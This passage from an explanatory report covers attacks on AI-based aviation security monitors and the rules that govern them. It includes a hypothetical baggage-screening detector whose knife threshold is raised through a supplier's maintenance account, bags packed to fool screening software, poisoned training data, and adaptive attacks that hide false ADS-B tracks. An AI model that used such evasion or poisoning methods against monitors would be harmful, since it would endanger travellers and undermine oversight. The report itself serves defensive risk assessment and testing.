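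The airport uses alarm-only screening and sends a random tenth of unflagged images to screeners. An intruder uses a supplier's maintenance account to raise the threshold for knives. Nine days later, a screener finds a knife in one of the sampled images. This could be an ordinary miss, so staff run ten bags with test knives through the scanner. The software misses six. If it normally misses 10%, the chance of six or more misses is about 1 in 7,000, so the duty manager treats the detector as compromised.

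Staff then isolate the detector by disconnecting it from the lanes and the supplier's network and blocking the maintenance account. They copy the model, settings, logs and original scans before anyone restarts or reinstalls the software, since a restart could erase evidence. They also warn the supplier and the national authority, because other airports may have the same problem. The scanners' separate explosives detection can continue if its software and settings pass their own checks.

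Until the detector is safe to use again, screeners view every image and the checkpoint runs at reduced capacity. The duty manager needs the authority to order this immediately, because waiting for the supplier to confirm the cause could leave the checkpoint vulnerable for hours.

Staff restore the detector by installing an approved version from a trusted source, because the latest backup could contain the altered threshold. They check its settings and replace the passwords and keys that the intruder could have obtained. They repeat the knife test and test other items, in case the intruder made more than one change. People continue to view every image for several days while the restored detector runs alongside them. The airport then returns to alarm-only screening one lane at a time.

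Aircraft systems have a similar problem after spoofing. OPSGROUP warns that a satellite receiver can appear normal to the crew while still holding false data. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA's *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) found that receivers often took more than 30 minutes to recover. IFALPA's *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference and Signal Manipulation* (2026) therefore recommends resetting the aircraft's systems on the ground after every flight that interference may have affected.

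The airport must also find out what the detector missed. About 180,000 bags passed through during the nine days. If the airport has kept the scans, the restored software can analyse them again. If it flags another 1% that the altered version cleared, staff would need 15 hours to examine the 1,800 images at 30 seconds each. If the airport deletes scans after two days, it can review only the last 40,000 bags and must use the random sample to make a rough estimate for the rest. Each knife found in the sample suggests that the software missed about 12 or 13, though an estimate based on a single knife is very uncertain.

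The flights have already landed, but the review can show whether the misses follow a pattern, such as one route, lane or group of travellers. The developer can also use it to identify which images to remove from any training data that treats cleared bags as harmless. If the attacker evaded an unaltered detector, running the same software again would probably repeat its mistakes, so people or a detector of a different design would have to review the scans.

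## What aviation and AI rules require

When an organisation discovers an attack on its monitor, both the organisation and the developer who supplied the monitor have legal duties. These duties depend more on the monitor's purpose than on its technology. Aviation safety law covers aircraft and air traffic, while aviation security law covers screening. There are separate rules for information security in organisations and for AI.

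| Monitor | EU rules on the equipment | EU rules on the organisation | How the EU AI Act reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positions, in air traffic control | Air traffic equipment rules | Part-IS and NIS2 | Through future aviation safety rules |
| Navigation interference, on board | Aircraft certification | Part-IS and NIS2 | Through future aviation safety rules |
| Network intrusions, in offices | None specific to aviation | Part-IS if safety is at stake, and NIS2 | Mostly does not |
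| Prohibited items, at checkpoints | Screening rules with confidential standards | Cybersecurity provisions of the screening rules, and NIS2 | Through future screening rules |

NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive for essential services, covers disruption that has no effect on safety, such as the loss of a crew-scheduling system. NIS2, Part-IS and the aviation security rules overlap so much that European officials have been comparing them. *June 2025 SC 216 Meeting Minutes Approved* (2026), from RTCA, a US body that writes aviation standards, mentions a draft document that maps the three against one another.

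### Part-IS and the security of organisations

Part-IS is the usual name for two EU regulations on information security risks that could affect aviation safety. According to EASA, one applies from 16 October 2025 and the other from 22 February 2026. The first covers airport operators and organisations that design or produce aircraft. The second covers airlines, maintenance and training organisations, air traffic services and the authorities that oversee them. Some organisations that work only with light aircraft are exempt, and others can ask for an exemption if they show that their activities create no such risk.

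Neither regulation mentions AI monitors, but both require an organisation to identify and manage security risks, detect security events, respond to incidents and recover from them. An AI monitor is relevant to these requirements both as a means of detecting attacks and as a possible target, so a risk assessment that lists it only as a protective measure is incomplete.

At its *Part-IS Implementation Workshop 2025* (2025), EASA stressed that Part-IS is a safety regulation, so an organisation starts with the possible harm to a flight and works back to the systems involved. Lufthansa Cargo explained that its operations staff choose a hazard, list the systems and data connected with it, and note which belong to other companies. They then decide how much confidentiality, integrity and availability each one needs, how soon staff must restore it, and to what earlier state.

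If an airline applied this method to a detector of navigation interference, the list would include the training data, the model's supplier and the channel that carries the alarm. The earlier state would be the last version of the model before any poisoning.

Article 1 of the regulation refers to data used in aviation as well as computer systems, so it seems to cover false radio messages that fool a detector, even when nobody has broken into a system. EASA's *ED Decision 2025/015/R* (2025), which contains guidance on Part-IS, describes a safety assessment and a security assessment that inform each other until the likelihood of a successful attack is low enough. That likelihood is harder to assess, because a detector's published miss rate can make it look far too low.

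Suppose, with invented numbers, that an air traffic service expects one serious attempt a year to insert a false track. Its detector misses 1% of the attacks in a standard test, and a comparison with radar fails to expose 10% of the false tracks that remain. The expected number of successes is

1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 a year

or one in 1,000 years. If the attacker can shape every false track to evade the detector, the 1% becomes 100% and the result is 0.1 a year, or one in ten years. A service that has never tested its detector against an attacker who adapts has no good reason to use the first figure.

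The duty to detect covers vulnerabilities as well as incidents. If researchers publish an attack on the type of model that an airline uses, the airline should reassess its own monitor without waiting for someone to try it. Organisations must also report incidents and vulnerabilities that may pose a significant risk to aviation safety within 72 hours of learning of them. An organisation may not discover slow poisoning, and so may not report it, until months after the attack began.

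Part-IS does not specifically require an organisation to test its detector by attacking it, but an authority could still decide that a risk assessment is incomplete without such a test.

### Screening rules

Baggage screening comes under the EU's aviation security regulation, 300/2008, and the detailed rules based on it. These require airports and airlines to identify the computer systems that are critical to security and protect them from cyberattack. Complying with these provisions counts as meeting most of Part-IS's requirements, but not those on reporting to the authorities.

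Raising the threshold for knives, as the intruder did in the airport example, would clearly be a cyberattack on a critical system. Packing a bag to fool the software is a less clear case, because it is evasion and involves no tampering. Protection against this kind of evasion depends on the equipment's performance standard and ECAC's test method, both of which are confidential. The public rules do not require screening software to be tested with bags designed to defeat it.

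### EASA's proposal on AI

EASA published its first proposed AI rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They cover AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works with them in a team (Level 2) (Unmanned Airspace, *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*). A detector that marks a track as doubtful would probably be Level 1, while one that hides tracks by itself under a controller's supervision would probably be Level 2.

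In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says developers should show how they collected, selected and labelled their data, and that the data represents the conditions in which the system will work. They should also test robustness, monitor performance and control which version is in use. But robustness here can mean coping with poor data or a faulty sensor, so a detector could pass a robustness test that includes no attacks.

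EASA's Concept Paper on machine learning, Issue 02, the earlier guidance on which EASA based the project, has a section on information security. Under it, an applicant should identify threats specific to machine learning that could affect safety, document how it will deal with them, and verify that the measures work. To verify a measure against evasion, someone has to attempt evasion, so the guidance comes close to asking for an adversarial test. It leaves the applicant and the authority to agree on how strong the attacker should be and what counts as a pass.

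According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA's proposal would at first limit how critical an AI system's function may be and would not allow safety-related AI to keep learning in use. The ban on continued learning would prevent gradual poisoning of a detector during operations, but not poisoning of the recordings the developer uses to train the next version.

EASA wants the amount of evidence to depend on how much people rely on the output. Its paper suggests that a tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its results, but that it does need qualification if it is used in a safety-related activity without such checks. This is close to the idea of detector authority. Under this approach, an organisation that stopped checking a detector's results could need new evidence for it, even if the detector had not changed.

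None of this is binding yet. Comments on the proposal closed on 10 March 2026, according to EASA's list of consultations. In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that the agency had not yet published its responses. A second proposal is supposed to connect the general framework to the rules for each part of aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that it was planned for 2026, but it had not appeared by the time of AVweb's report.

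The project's terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list the regulations that the agency intends to amend, including those on air traffic services, ground equipment and airports. The list also includes one of the two Part-IS regulations, so Part-IS may eventually mention AI explicitly. It does not include the aviation security regulations, so baggage screening seems to lie outside the project, although it is the only field in which airports already use learned detectors every day.

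### The EU AI Act and its limited reach

Article 15 of the *EU AI Act* (2024) requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 15(4), on robustness, covers errors, faults and inconsistencies, while Article 15(5), on cybersecurity, covers attempts by people to alter what the system does. Researchers often treat these two problems together. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes research on robustness as concerned with unwanted changes in a model's output, whether or not an adversary caused them.

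Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act requires developers to take measures, where appropriate, against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality and the exploitation of flaws in the model. Article 15(4) requires developers of systems that continue to learn after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed into later training. A screening product that learned from the bags it had cleared would run this risk.

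These provisions are more specific about attacks than any aviation rule in force, but they hardly apply directly to aviation. Article 2(2) exempts high-risk products from most of the Act if they fall under the laws listed in Annex I, Section B. That list includes the aviation security regulation and the main aviation safety regulation, though the entry for the safety regulation, as adopted in 2024, refers specifically to unmanned aircraft.

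Under Article 108 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopts aviation safety rules on AI systems that are safety components. Article 102 creates a similar duty for rules on security equipment, which would include baggage scanners. This leaves the Commission more freedom than if it had to apply the requirements. Two monitors with similar weaknesses could therefore face different rules, depending on which rules the Commission revises first.

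Intrusion detection in airline and airport offices falls outside the high-risk category for another reason. The Act treats safety components of some critical infrastructure as high-risk, but under recital 55, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. Defensive software therefore avoids a long approval process. However, an airline buying such software will have to ask the developer whether it was tested against evasion or poisoning, because the airline cannot assume that this was done under the Act.

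A set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports. A summary by the European Parliament gives the new dates for high-risk obligations:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems;
- 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in products under EU sectoral law.

Any duty for airports to make their baggage software resist attack would have to come from new screening rules, so neither date is a deadline for it. The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which could exclude some monitors that only advise people. Its changes for aviation are small. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* calls them a technical correction, and *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from the Parliament's research service, says they are meant to apply the high-risk requirements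 consistently across civil aviation.

### A draft standard for testing

The Act leaves the technical detail to standards. The relevant one for Article 15(5) is *Artificial intelligence* (prEN 18282), a draft on the cybersecurity of AI systems from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. If the EU cites the final version in its Official Journal, developers who follow it will be presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the Act.

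The draft went out for comment on 7 May 2026, and the catalogue lists 12 January 2027 as its publication date. That date may slip, since the comment stage began more than eight months after its listed due date of 27 August 2025. The text may also change in response to comments.

Its structure fits the problems of security monitors well. For each type of attack, it has clauses on prevention, detection, response, resolution and control. Its chapter on testing covers resistance to poisoning, adversarial testing, red teams (testers who play the attacker) and acceptance criteria. Separate clauses cover what testers assume the attacker knows and which events in a system's life cycle should trigger new tests.

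The draft's definition of an adversarial example fits less well. It describes an input with a small perturbation compared with a typical one, but the objects in the X-Adv experiments changed the X-ray image a great deal. A tester who took the definition literally might leave out the most realistic attack on a baggage scanner, although the draft's broader definition of model evasion would include it. The draft leaves conventional cybersecurity, including stolen passwords and unprotected servers, to other standards, so an airport that followed it perfectly could still lose control of its detector through a supplier's maintenance account.

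Aviation organisations can use the standard without waiting for the Commission. The draft permits its use for systems that the Act does not class as high-risk, so an airline or airport could include the testing clauses in a purchase contract.

### The United States

US and European authorities use closely related security standards for aircraft. DO-326A describes the process a manufacturer follows to assess security risks during certification, and DO-356A describes the methods. Both concern "intentional unauthorised electronic interaction", which includes malicious software and forged data but not physical attacks or jamming. The standards would cover a learned detector on an aircraft's data bus if the manufacturer relied on it as a security measure.

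DO-356A also calls for refutation, meaning tests that try to disprove the claim that a system is secure. This is the right way to test a learned model, and a certification authority could ask for the tests to include attacks on the model. But the standards date from 2014 and 2018 and were not written for learned models. An applicant who ran conventional penetration tests, in which testers try to break into the software, could leave the model's decisions untested.

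The FAA has long imposed aircraft cybersecurity requirements case by case. In 2024, it proposed general rules for large aeroplanes, engines and propellers. According to the Aerospace Industries Association, which represents US manufacturers, comments closed on 21 October 2024 and the industry expected a final rule before the first quarter of 2026. The draft guidance refers to the standards from RTCA and its European counterpart. A wider FAA rulemaking committee on cybersecurity planned to first meet on 17 June 2025, according to the RTCA minutes.

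Guidance on AI has developed separately from guidance on security. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which changes in use. The distinction matters for poisoning, but the roadmap is a plan and does not require anyone to test a model against an attacker. In the same year, the Aerospace Industries Association's *Securing Artificial Intelligence Machine Learning Aviation* criticised work on AI standards for neglecting deliberate attacks. If AI and security work remain separate, specialists in each field may assume that the other field's assessment covers attacks on the model.

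Under US law, explosives detection equipment used in screening must be certified to find the amounts, types and configurations of explosive that an attacker would be likely to use, under realistic operating conditions. This requirement does not cover the guns and knives that newer software is also meant to detect. The detailed detection standards are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the tests include bags designed to defeat a particular algorithm.

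Since March 2023, TSA has required certain airports and airlines to separate their networks, control access to critical systems and monitor those systems continuously. As with Part-IS, an operator could use a learned detector to meet the monitoring requirement, but would then have to protect the detector too.

### What a regulator could ask about one monitor

EASA's paper for the Asian and Pacific authorities suggests questions for early discussions with an applicant. The table applies them to a hypothetical case in which an air traffic service wants to use a learned detector that marks suspicious ADS-B tracks on controllers' displays. The evidence in the table is illustrative and based on the attacks and tests in earlier sections, not on a list issued by EASA.

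| Subject of EASA's questions | Evidence the service could provide | Evidence that would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Intended function | The airspace covered, and proof that the detector cannot hide a track | A description of the model |
| Safety impact | The largest position error that each kind of attacker can hide | A miss rate for a fixed set of attacks |
| Data and model | The origin of each recording, each receiver's share, and comparisons with radar | A statement that the traffic is genuine |
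| Human role | Controllers' responses to rare, unannounced attacks in a simulator | A record of completed training |
| Monitoring in use | The number of messages analysed, and results on secret test attacks after each update | The percentage of time the software was running |
| The authority's access | The right to have independent testers attack a copy of the model | The supplier's summary of its own tests |

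The authority could already ask for much of this. An air traffic service in the EU must assess the safety of changes to its systems, and Part-IS also requires it to assess security risks. The evidence on safety impact is the weak point, because these rules include no public requirement to test the detector against an attacker who adapts and no public limit on the size of a hidden error.

Suppose the service runs that test anyway and finds that an outsider can hide a position error of 0.8 nautical miles, while someone with a copy of the model can hide an error of 4. If a controller sees two aircraft five nautical miles apart and one of the positions is false, the true distance could be as little as 4.2 nautical miles in the first case and 1 in the second. The authority might then approve the detector where radar also covers the traffic, but refuse to let the service rely on it to reduce spacing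 anywhere else. It would also have good reason to ask who holds copies of the model.
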